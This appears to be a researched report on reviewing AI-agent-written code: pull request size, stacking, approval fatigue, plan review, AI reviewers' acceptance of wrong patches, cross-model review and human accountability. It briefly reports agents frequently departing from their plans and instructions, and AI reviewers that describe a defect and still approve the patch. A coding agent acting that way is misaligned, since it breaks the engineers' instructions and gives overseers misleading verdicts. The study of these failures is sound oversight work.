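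They then measured whether the smaller commits helped coding agents repair 453 patches that had broken existing behaviour. Because every version could run, a search through the history could identify the commit that probably introduced the fault. With this information, one model's success rate rose from 26.9 to 31.3 percent and another's from 30.8 to 36.0 percent. Of four other models tested on a smaller sample, two improved, one showed no change, and GPT-6 Luna did slightly worse.

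Five of the six models also broke other behaviour more often when they had the split history. In one attempt, a misleading commit message made an agent keep doubting a correct repair. A model wrote the commit messages after reading the finished patch, so they describe what the code appears to do. For the payment loop, such a message might be "Retry timed-out payments". No human reviewers took part, so the results show only that smaller commits can help agents find and repair faults.

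### How large a pull request should be

Engineers often advise keeping a review to 200 to 400 lines. The advice goes back to a mid-2000s study in which SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software, examined about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Reviewers recorded fewer defects per thousand lines when changes were larger.

This evidence only weakly supports a precise limit. The study measured the density of defects reviewers found, and nobody knew how many they had missed. If larger changes contain more routine code, the density would fall even if reviewers found every defect. The changes also came from people at one company, and SmartBear had a commercial interest in the subject. The range is a sensible warning level for a tired reviewer, but a change below 200 lines, such as the payment loop, can still be dangerous.

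Newer data suggest that the smallest pull requests are not always the safest. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects, counting only pull requests that changed at least two files. Among files that the next pull request modified again, the share modified as part of a bug fix was over 60 percent when the original pull request had changed two or three files, 35 percent when it had changed ten, and over 59 percent when it had changed more than 20. The paper suggests that a very small pull request may leave out context a reviewer needs.

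But pull request size was only weakly associated with later bug fixes, and a bug fix in the same file may be unrelated to the earlier change. Small pull requests may also be more common in files that already have problems. The researchers warn against treating ten files as a target.

Their figures on attention are more useful. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7 percent, so ten more files would lower them by about 60 percent. Some of this drop would happen even if reviewers stayed equally careful, because the same number of comments would be spread over more files. They also cite an experiment in which 106 participants were 64 percent more likely to find a fault in the first file than in the last. If the checkout code were the last of 20 files in the diff, a reviewer might miss a fault in it.

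### What agents have done to pull request size

Pull requests at Meta, which engineers there call diffs, have become larger and more frequent. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that significant lines of code per human-landed diff rose by 105.9 percent in a year. Diffs per developer rose by 51 percent, and Meta attributes more than 80 percent of that increase to agents. If both figures apply to the same diffs, each developer was landing about three times as many lines a month. The share of diffs that received a review within 24 hours fell.

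He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, found a similar pattern at a software company whose management had told engineers to double their output of pull requests with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. After the order, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored had a median of 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others. Houck reports that the median size grew by 64 percent in data from DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity.

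Agents do not always write longer changes than people, though. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests in the AIDev dataset and found relatively small differences in the number of lines. Agents and people differed more clearly in how many files they changed and how they divided the work into commits.

Most pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied would already meet the usual limit of 200 lines, since the median was 61. But each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Splitting the changes further would make each one easier to read but would also lengthen the queue.

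### Waiting, switching and automatic approval

Every review takes some fixed time, and *DeputyDev* (2025) identifies switching from other work as the largest part of it. Suppose that switching takes ten minutes and that reading the full payment change, including the surrounding code, takes 60. One review would take 70 minutes. Three reviews at separate times would take 90, so splitting the change would have to save at least 20 minutes of reading to make up the difference. A reviewer who reads the whole stack in one sitting avoids most of this extra time.

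Stacks can also take longer to merge. *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems* (Belhouchette, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) compared changes in 29,580 stacks with single changes of similar size in 15 open-source projects. Stacked changes took a median of 2.6 times as long to merge and went through 1.5 times as many revisions. Changes in the middle of a stack had the most revisions, since they had to wait for the changes below them while still receiving comments of their own. In OpenStack, a group of cloud-computing projects, stacked changes also triggered many more CI runs.

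The same would happen at the shop if a reviewer asked for a different identifier design. The agent would have to update the retries and the error type too, CI would rerun, and anyone who had approved those steps might need to review them again. The agent could make the updates quickly, but the wait for reviewers would be just as long.

Stacking may not cause all of these delays, because developers may stack their most difficult work and the comparison matched changes only by size. In ONAP, a group of telecommunications projects with lighter automatic checks, smaller stacked changes took about as long as single ones.

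Frequent requests for approval can also lead engineers to approve out of habit. One engineer told Felder and colleagues that an agent's repeated confirmation requests had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking closely. Approving a command is a different task from approving a pull request, but people can fall into the habit of approving either without careful review.

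At the company He et al. studied, the share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent as the volume grew. The share that people approved without comment stayed at about 50 percent. Reviewers may read code carefully and still approve it without comment, so this does not prove that they had stopped checking. But a team that splits its work should limit how many steps it asks one person to approve, and group the trivial ones.

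### Approving the plan before the code

An engineer can correct a plan before the agent writes any code. For the payment change, the plan might read "Call `charge` up to three times, then raise `PaymentFailed`". The engineer could point out that three retries need four attempts, and ask what catches the new error. But the plan would probably not mention identifiers unless the agent had opened the payment client.

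Felder and colleagues found this problem in interviews with ten practitioners, most of them at large software companies. Participants often checked whether the agent had understood the request but not whether its proposal would work. One described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Six skimmed plans or limited their time on them, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. Some had sensible reasons, such as expecting to inspect the code later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the code line by line.

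The researchers built a tool, Waypoint, that sets out a plan's assumptions and lets the engineer comment on each part or add conditions the code must meet. In an experiment, 16 developers used both Waypoint and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With Waypoint, more of their corrections concerned the software's behaviour and how to verify it. They reported feeling more in control, but reviewing took longer. These results don't show that the code had fewer faults.

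*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, a 2026 case study, describes a single change to 189 files that went ahead without human code review. Instead, the written specification was checked repeatedly against the existing code until the checks produced no new findings. The agent then wrote the change and audited it against the specification. This may be more realistic than reading every line of a change too large for anyone to hold in mind at once. But it is only one case, and an error in the specification could pass both the checks and the audit.

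Agents also do not always follow their plans. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 agent runs in which agents frequently departed from their instructions. Good plans helped agents resolve more issues, while poor plans led to worse results than no plan. An engineer who had approved a plan to send one identifier per payment would still need to check that the code does so.

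## AI systems as reviewers of AI-written code

A team with more pull requests than its engineers can read may use an AI reviewer, another language model that examines each proposed change and reports any faults. In 2024, before coding agents were common, researchers at OpenAI trained "critic" models to find bugs in other models' code. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) write in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* that such models catch more bugs but often nitpick. Newer AI reviewers have the same trade-off.

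### What a reviewer receives and returns

The simplest AI reviewer receives only the diff and the description. Others also get the original request, the rest of the codebase, and tools for running commands. For the payment change, a reviewer with only the diff could find the wrong retry count, but would need the codebase to find the other two faults. If it could also run code, it could demonstrate the double charge with a fake payment provider. An engineer could then repeat the run instead of relying on the reviewer's conclusion.

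The model returns comments, a verdict, or both. According to GitHub, Copilot's reviews are comments by default and do not count towards the approvals a pull request needs. Each issue is labelled high, medium or low severity. Under guidance from the UK's Ministry of Justice, these reviews are advice and do not replace human review or testing. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot give approvals that do count. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that this is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and new commits cancel the approval. A team can also make an AI reviewer's verdict a required check, so that a rejection blocks the merge.

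An AI reviewer's mistakes matter more when its verdict can block or approve a change. A mistaken comment wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time, while a mistaken block delays a correct change until somebody overrules it. A mistaken approval could let the double charge reach customers without anyone having read the code.

### How often AI reviewers accept wrong patches

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as code reviewers. Each model reviewed the same 90 agent-written patches for Django at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. All the patches had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but 55 were wrong and 35 correct according to labels based mainly on the stronger SWE-ABS tests.

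The reviewers had the bug report and the codebase with the patch applied. They could read files, run commands and write their own tests, but they had no internet access and could not see the official fix, the scoring tests or any messages from the agent that wrote the patch. They were told to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
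|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 | $0.008 |

All three models accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low, though Sonnet's improvement narrowly missed statistical significance. Opus made nearly all of its improvement by medium effort. Haiku at high effort came close to Opus at about a fifteenth of the cost. In 28 reviews, most of them at low effort, the model gave its verdict without reasoning first, and it approved the patch in all 28.

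Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 fully described a behaviour that made it wrong, and another 64 partly described one. For the payment change, such a reviewer would write "each attempt gets a new identifier" and then approve it. An engineer who read only the verdict would miss the description of the defect.

Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, because the bug report may not have required the behaviour that the patch's failing test checked. A Claude model judged that the report did not require it for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, did require it for six, and was unclear for 14. (The other three had no failing test.) No person checked these judgements. Across all nine settings, the reviewers accepted the 32 patches in 65 percent of reviews, and the six whose reports did require the behaviour in 31 percent. Excluding the 32, they still accepted wrong patches in 49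 percent of reviews, so tests that went beyond the bug report seem to explain only part of the problem.

The rejections were better supported. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included either an input and its output or a command the reviewer had run and its result. In 18 of the 27 mistaken rejections, the reviewer had found a real defect, but the official fix has it too.

Opus may also have memorized some of the fixes during training. Given only the bug reports, it reproduced 67 percent of the lines changed in the official fixes, excluding lines already in the reports. At high effort, it accepted 57 percent of the wrong patches when it could reproduce the whole fix and 31 percent when it could reproduce only part. Perhaps it accepted patches that resembled the fix it had memorized, but those issues may also have been harder to review. It could not have memorized fixes to a company's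 private code, so its error rates there might be different.

Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that runs this kind of review on agents' code, and Zhang is a member of the project. Their conclusion that no setting is a strong gate is unfavorable to the product. They registered their plan for the Opus experiment in advance, but the Sonnet and Haiku comparisons are exploratory. Claude Opus 5.5 also wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the paper.

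AI reviewers can do much better on easier material. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six models reviewed short Python and Java programs against written requirements. They accepted only 1.0 percent of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7 percent of the correct ones. When the models also had to explain each rejection and propose a fix, they accepted 0.8 percent of the buggy programs and rejected 5.9 percent of the correct ones. Their fixes for buggy programs passed the tests 93.1 percent of the time.

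These programs were self-contained, so the models did not have to work out how the code interacted with other files. The wrong Django patches had also passed the project's tests, which would have caught many of the easier faults. A team that runs its AI reviewer after CI should therefore expect results closer to the Django results than to Farrag's.

### How many accepted patches are still wrong

A reviewer's error rates do not directly give the chance that a patch it approves is wrong. That also depends on how many wrong patches come in. Across all nine settings, the Claude reviewers accepted wrong patches in 290 of 495 reviews and rejected correct ones in 27 of 315. Suppose that 16.7 percent of incoming patches are wrong, which is the share of passing Django patches that the SWE-ABS tests reject. For 1,000 patches:

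```
wrong patches accepted:      167 × 290/495         ≈  98
correct patches accepted:    833 × (1 − 27/315)    ≈ 762
wrong share of accepted:     98 / (98 + 762)       ≈ 11%
```

Review therefore reduces the share of wrong patches from about 17 percent to 11 percent. Shen and colleagues found that the share after review ranged from about 9 percent for Opus at high effort to 14 percent for Haiku at low effort.

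The reviewer would also reject 69 wrong patches and 71 correct ones. About half of its rejections would be mistaken, even though it rejects fewer than 9 percent of correct patches, because correct patches are five times as common as wrong ones. The rejected patches are still a good place for an engineer to look for faults, since about half of them are wrong, compared with one in six of all incoming patches.

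If half the incoming patches were wrong, about 39 percent of the accepted ones would be wrong too. *RepoMAS* (2026) reports that 37.5 percent of the patches a different AI validator accepted were wrong. Only 13.8 percent of the agents' initial patches on those tasks were correct.

These calculations assume that the reviewer's error rates don't change when the mix of patches does. The pooled counts come from repeated reviews of only 90 patches, all for one project, so they are less certain than counts from 810 separate patches would be.

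### When a second reader helps

A second reader helps to the extent that its errors differ from those of the author and of anyone who has already reviewed the code. For two reviewers:

```
P(both miss a fault) = P(A misses it) × P(B misses it, given that A did)
```

A second reviewer adds less when it tends to miss the same faults as the first. If each reviewer misses 40 percent of faults and their errors are unrelated, 16 percent of faults get past both. If they always miss the same faults, 40 percent get past both, and the second review adds nothing. A reviewer can also share the errors of the agent that wrote the code, for example by misreading "up to three times" in the same way.

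Zietsman argues that models from the same family are likely to share blind spots because they share training data. A reviewer from a different family may help. But Zietsman adds that without an outside statement of what the code should do, even an unrelated model can only check the code against itself.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of Claude's work, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. A review by the same Claude model in a fresh session found 56 errors, and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. Combined, the two reviews found 85 errors, or 56.7 percent, compared with 42.7 percent for two Claude reviews.

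The two models still found more of the same errors than chance would predict. If their findings had been independent, 56 × 64 / 150 ≈ 24 errors would have appeared in both reviews, and the pair would have found 96 in total. Instead, 35 appeared in both. The extra overlap could simply be because some errors are easier for any reviewer to find.

The mixed pair's advantage may also have come from GPT-5.4's ability. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, compared with 82 for the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. On the code alone, Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 on a measure combining errors found and false alarms avoided. A program matched the findings to the planted errors without a manual check. Claude found between 29 and 56 errors per run, and the main comparison used the run with 56.

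The reviewer's strength clearly mattered in an experiment reported in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 programming-contest problems, then reviewed their own drafts and each other's. The reviewer could not run the code and had to submit either the original program or a revised version.

| Author of draft | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Drafts repaired | Drafts broken |
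|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Claude improved Codex's drafts, but Codex made Claude's worse, so choosing a reviewer from a different model family is not enough to ensure improvement. Codex also repaired many of its own drafts, so reviewing with the same model can be worthwhile. Claude's drafts left less room for improvement, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the reviewer's skill from that of the draft's quality. The experiment also measured rewriting more than judgement, because reviewers rewrote the drafts. If the reviewer could only comment, the author could have kept the 13 working drafts that Codex broke.

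Zietsman's other small experiments, which also used planted faults, suggest that the kind of fault matters too. Claude found five textbook faults, including an off-by-one error, in every review, even though it had written the code. The wrong retry count is a fault of this kind.

The results were different for rules from specialist fields. Zietsman had four reviewers check five functions five times each: Claude, Codex, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q, which also ran on a Claude model. All four consistently found a fault in an electricity-billing function. Another function had the required fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft swapped. Only Gemini found this error, and it did so every time. Claude stated the swapped figures as the correct rule in all five reviews.

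The fifth function broke the medical coding rule that an injury's external cause cannot be the principal diagnosis. No model found this fault in any of the 20 reviews. Tests written from the rules caught all five faults, but their author already knew what to look for. A different model can therefore help if it applies a rule that the code's author missed, but adding models does not help if none of them applies it.

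At the shop, the missing rule might be how long the provider keeps request identifiers. AI reviewers with access only to the shop's code could not check this. Giving them the provider's documentation would help more than adding another model.

### Reviewing strong agents with weaker models

A smaller or older model costs less to run and may make different errors from the agent, but it may not be able to follow the agent's work. Guo and colleagues tested six such reviewers on 154 runs of an agent using GPT-5.4. Of the resulting patches, 101 failed the official tests, and 76 of those left out something they needed.

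In one example, Django was supposed to reject any value other than true or false for a search option. The agent added a test and a check that the value was in `(True, False)`. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the check still accepted 1. The diff looks like a sensible fix, and to find the fault a reviewer has to know how Python compares these values or test the check with 1.

When the reviewers saw only patches, they missed most omissions. One small model, Llama-3.1 8B, missed all nine in an initial set. The researchers then gave the reviewers an unverified summary of the requirements, the changed code and possible omissions. With this summary, GPT-4.1 caught 91 percent of the defective patches in that set but also rejected 86 percent of the acceptable ones.

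Next, the researchers gave the reviewers the results of the official tests. On another 122 runs, five of the six caught more defective patches and rejected fewer acceptable ones than they had with the unchecked summary. Two of them made no mistakes. But the same tests had determined which patches counted as defective, so the reviewers mainly had to read the results correctly. Guo and colleagues present their performance as an upper limit on what weak reviewers could do with reliable evidence. Larger models were not consistently better. With the unchecked summary, the largest model of known size, at 235 billion parameters, caught 28 percent of the defective patches, while the smallest, at 8 billion, caught 70 percent.

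A working team does not have official tests for a new change. Guo and colleagues therefore tried a sequence of automatic checks:

1. Reject the submission if it changes no code.
2. Reject it if the patch causes an error that static analysis can find.
3. Have a language model write a test for the requested behaviour, and keep the test only if it fails on the old code. Accept the patch if the test now passes, and reject it if the test still fails.
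4. If there is still no decision, ask the 8-billion-parameter model to review the evidence five times and take a majority vote.

On 121 runs, this method caught 76 percent of the defective patches but also rejected 66 percent of the acceptable ones. The small model made 19 of the 21 mistaken rejections. The generated tests were not very reliable either. Of the patches that passed their test, only 30 percent were acceptable, compared with 26 percent overall. Of those that failed, 82 percent were defective, compared with 74 percent overall.

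A pass would also be weak evidence that the payment change is correct. If the test-writing model had written the same test as the agent, the third check would have passed despite the double charge.

### Working backwards from the patch

A reviewer can also be made more independent by hiding information from it. When a model reads a patch alongside the request, the request can influence how it interprets the code. To avoid this, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, built a tool called RETRACE. After an agent produces a patch, the tool prompts a language model to:

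1. Reconstruct the agent's reasoning from the request and the trajectory, without seeing the patch.
2. Describe the problem that the patch appears to solve, using the patch and the trajectory but with the request removed.
3. Compare this description with the real request, and decide whether they match fully, partly or not at all.
4. Check the patch against the reconstructed reasoning, then either submit it or give the agent a plan for revising it.

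On the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, RETRACE raised the success rate of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 56.2 to 63.2 percent, and that of one using MiniMax M2.5 from 75.8 to 79.4 percent. Self-Refine, which instead had the model review its patch against the original request, used a similar amount of computation to RETRACE and slightly lowered both success rates. In each case the same model wrote and reviewed the patch, so RETRACE's advantage did not come from using a different model as the reviewer.

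With different agent software, ordinary self-review did nearly as well as RETRACE. On 120 tasks, GPT-5 mini solved 37.5 percent alone, 53.3 percent with Self-Refine and 56.7 percent with RETRACE, so most of the gain there may have come simply from reviewing the work again. Li and colleagues ran each configuration only once. They also counted a patch as successful if it passed the benchmark's tests, so some of the extra successes may be wrong.

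The model is still given most of the trajectory, so it may repeat the agent's misunderstandings. The method also depends on a clear request. For the payment change, comparing the model's description with the request could reveal the missing attempt and the new error. It could reveal the double charge only if the model also had information about how the payment client makes its identifiers.

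## What human approval means in practice

Tests, CI and AI reviewers can check a pull request, but most teams still ask a person to approve it. On GitHub, approving takes a few clicks. The pull request then shows who approved it and when, but not what that person did before approving it.

A reviewer approved the shop's payment change, and the approval could have meant any of four things:

| What the approval might certify | What it would mean for the payment change |
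|---|---|
| The reviewer read it | They looked at all seven changed lines |
| The reviewer understood it | They knew how the client makes identifiers and which errors the checkout code catches |
| The reviewer saw evidence for it | They saw a relevant test pass, such as one that counts charges |
| The reviewer accepts responsibility for it | They will answer for it if customers pay twice |

One of these can be true without the others. The shop's reviewer read the lines and saw the tests pass, but did not understand what the loop would do. An engineer who trusts the team's tests might accept responsibility for a change without opening it.

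The difference matters more when an agent writes the code. If the engineer who requested the change doesn't study the result, the reviewer may be the only person who could understand it before the merge.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

The most detailed record of how review changes under this pressure comes from the software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. He et al. followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. The chief technology officer set the target in June 2025, and the developers reached it in the tenth month.

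To estimate how much of the gain came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. They estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the doubling occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and the data cannot show how much of it AI caused. The 1.5 estimate is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it.

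The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because it had more developers, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent, overtaking human review within months of the order.

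Percentages hide part of the change because the total grew so much. Scaling the early-2025 volume to 100 pull requests gives these rough counts:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 145 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on rose, but only about as much as the growth in reviewers would explain. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Nearly all the extra work therefore ended in silent approval or no human review at all. One would expect this if each reviewer has a limited amount of close attention to give. But some silent approvals may have been careful, for example where an AI reviewer had already raised the points a person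 would have made.

Reviewers don't seem to have rushed AI-written changes more than others. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Pull requests labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9 percent more human comments, and took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first human review.

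### What a steady revert rate can detect

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of the company's pull requests. That share might have risen if thinner review had let many more faults through. The number of reverts per developer rose, but more slowly than the number of pull requests. He and colleagues also found that, in the 7 and 14 days after merging an AI-authored change, engineers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature.

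He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. But engineers revert a change only when they notice a fault, trace it to that change and can undo it cleanly. At the shop, the first sign of the double charge might be a customer's complaint six weeks later. The engineer who investigated would probably keep the retries and correct the identifier, which would count as an ordinary bug fix. The fix would fall outside the 14 days, and it wouldn't count against the original author if a different engineer made it. The lost orders might not lead to any pull request, because people might not connect them with the code.

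The revert figures also count pull requests that undo something, without linking each one to the change it undid, so they cannot show whether AI-written changes were undone more often than others.

### Review records in open-source projects

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined review records for 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects. About 61 percent had no recorded review and another 23 percent had reviews only from AI agents, so about 84 percent had no recorded human review.

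Somebody may still have looked at them. Maintainers can read a change and merge it without commenting, and the researchers counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody had approved it. Silent approval was the most common kind of human review at the company He and colleagues studied, so the 84 percent could include many pull requests that somebody had reviewed. It also includes pull requests that maintainers rejected, some of which may not have needed a review.

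Agents may not be the reason for the missing reviews either. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, 69.9 percent of pull requests from agents had no recorded human involvement, compared with 69.2 percent of those from people. The higher overall figure therefore seems to come mostly from the kinds of projects agents worked on.

Among pull requests in those shared projects that received any review, people were the only reviewers for 25 percent of the human-written ones but only 8 percent of the agent-written ones. About 26 percent of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a style error, compared with under 2 percent on human-written changes. The remaining comments were not all assessments of the code, since the researchers counted "lgtm" and "thanks" as human review. The data come from AIDev, so the proportions may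 have changed since.

The missing record is a problem for an engineer investigating a fault, even if the review took place. If the shop looked back at the payment change after a complaint, it would find an approval with no comment and could not tell whether the reviewer had misjudged lost replies or never considered them.

### Whether review is holding back releases

If people have to approve what agents write, faster coding should increase finished software by less than it increases code written. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tests this by combining internal Microsoft records with public GitHub data. It covers three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, assistants that edit code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

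According to Quartz (2026), autocomplete increased the amount of code developers submitted for review by about 40 percent, and adding conversational assistants brought the increase to 140 percent. MIT Sloan reports that coding activity rose by as much as 180 percent and releases rose by 30 percent.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks, and estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero they would be useless except in fixed proportions, and higher values mean easier replacement. In economists's usual formula, if AI and human effort start at 1 and have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

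```
output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

AI = 1,  human = 1:            output = 1
AI = 3,  human = 1:            output ≈ 1.24
AI without limit, human = 1:   output ≈ 1.26
```

The equal weights are only an illustration, but they show why the estimate matters. Tripling the AI's contribution raises output by about 24 percent, and adding even more AI cannot raise the gain above 26 percent unless people also do more.

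Human effort here includes much more than review, such as deciding what to build and preparing releases. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces but no increase in total usage. Faster approval would not increase usage if the limit is demand for software.

A study by two Harvard economists, Fiona Chen and James Stratton, is consistent with this. Jellyfish, the company that supplied the data, describes a preliminary version that covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. AI made coding faster without an apparent loss of quality, but the number of features shipped did not increase significantly. Jellyfish suggests that review, testing or design could be the limiting step, but also that engineers may be spending the time they save on more thorough reviews, which would partly explain why they didn't ship more features.

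Two measurements of review time disagree, and neither shows how well reviewers understood the code. Jellyfish reports from its own data that pull requests are moving through companies faster. Shen and colleagues cite records from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose 91 percent in teams with high AI adoption. These could both be true if some companies approve most changes quickly while others read them closely, or if the two measurements start and end at different points in the process.

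### What reviewers say they require

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written changes. Of the 239 practitioners whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed, 61.1 percent said they required more evidence for these than for human-written ones, and 11.3 percent said they required less. The survey also asked what they would do if part of a change was probably right but they could not verify it in time:

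| Most typical response | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Approve it and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Block it until the doubt is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| It varies | 5.0% | 5.4% |

They also look for different evidence when an AI wrote the code. For non-trivial logic, 71 percent would ask a human author for clarification, but only 50 percent would ask the person who had prompted an AI. More would run or inspect the tests (65 percent, compared with 52 percent for human-written code). About a fifth would rewrite some of the logic themselves to check it, nearly twice the share for human-written code. Rewriting it takes up much of the time that delegating was supposed to save.

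These answers are hard to reconcile with a company where a third of pull requests had no human review and nearly half had only a silent approval. The respondents were different people, and many worked on open-source projects, where a maintainer can usually refuse a change without holding up a colleague. But the survey also asked about one doubtful change at a time, and a reviewer with 20 changes waiting may never read one closely enough to have a specific doubt.

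In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69 percent of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write, yet 52 percent said they carefully reviewed most or all of it. At least 42 of the 203 respondents must have given both answers. Some may be keeping up now but expect the effort to become unsustainable. Others may consider a review careful even if they don't read every line, since 63 percent compared the output with the requirements and 53 percent concentrated on understanding the approach. Only 38 percent relied on automated tests or CI. Half found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, so even the careful reviewers may be missing some.

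Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, asked developers at one large multinational software company how their reviewing had changed. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft. The team interviewed 24 developers, most chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590, though each question went to only some of them. About 9 percent of the people they emailed responded.

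Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56 percent of respondents and easier for 22 percent. Just over a third said that, at least half the time, they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Some of the pressure came from colleagues. One interviewee said of pull request authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

Using AI to review code did not seem to help developers keep up with reviews. None of four measures of AI review, such as how often people used it, was associated with less difficulty keeping up, and people who had used AI for review at all reported slightly more. Developers with the longest queues may be the most likely to try AI review, so this doesn't show that it makes things worse. Most respondents thought that AI had made their reviews better (78 percent) and faster (68 percent). It may have helped with each review while the number of reviews kept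 growing. But 46 percent also worried, at least half the time, that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

In the survey, 47 percent of respondents also said that pull request descriptions lacking necessary context had become less common, while 20 percent said they had become more common. But 49 percent said that authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, compared with 26 percent who said this had become rarer. A reviewer may therefore get a fuller written explanation from an author who can't answer questions about the change.

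### Who answers for a merged change

When a reviewer approves an agent's change, several people could be responsible for it: the engineer who wrote the request, the one who submitted the result, the reviewer, and whoever maintains the code afterwards. These may all be the same person in a small team, but in a larger one each may assume that another has checked the change. At the shop, the engineer who asked for retries might expect the reviewer to find any problems, while the reviewer might expect that engineer to know how payments work. The change could then have both their names on it without either of them having opened the payment client.

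In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 29.3 percent of respondents listed unclear ownership among their main reasons to stop reviewing an AI-written change, compared with 14.6 percent for a human-written one. The expertise of the person prompting the AI influenced initial trust for 57.5 percent, while the AI tool's reputation did so for 32.3 percent. This pattern makes sense if respondents want someone who can explain the change and repair it later.

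Some of Newman and colleagues' interviewees thought responsibility had shifted to reviewers. One had tried to guide an author's agent through a series of corrections, which it never got right, and described the result as "zero responsibility on the authors". Another avoided running an AI reviewer on colleagues' pull requests because they would have to verify everything it reported.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* uses the term "reviewability debt" for the explaining and checking that a reviewer has to do because nobody did it before submission. Even a correct change can leave a lot of this work. If the agent had written a perfect retry loop but nobody had recorded how the identifiers worked, the reviewer would still have to find out.

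Some open-source projects now assign this work explicitly. The same paper cites a count by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. Of these policies, 78 percent allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51 percent required contributors to disclose them, and 74 percent required human involvement.

Naming a responsible person settles who has to deal with a fault, but it makes faults less likely only if that person has time to investigate and the authority to refuse a change. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said they had to merge three pull requests a week, and others thought that such counts mattered more in performance reviews than quality did. Under those conditions, an engineer can be fully accountable for a change and still have good reason to approve it quickly.

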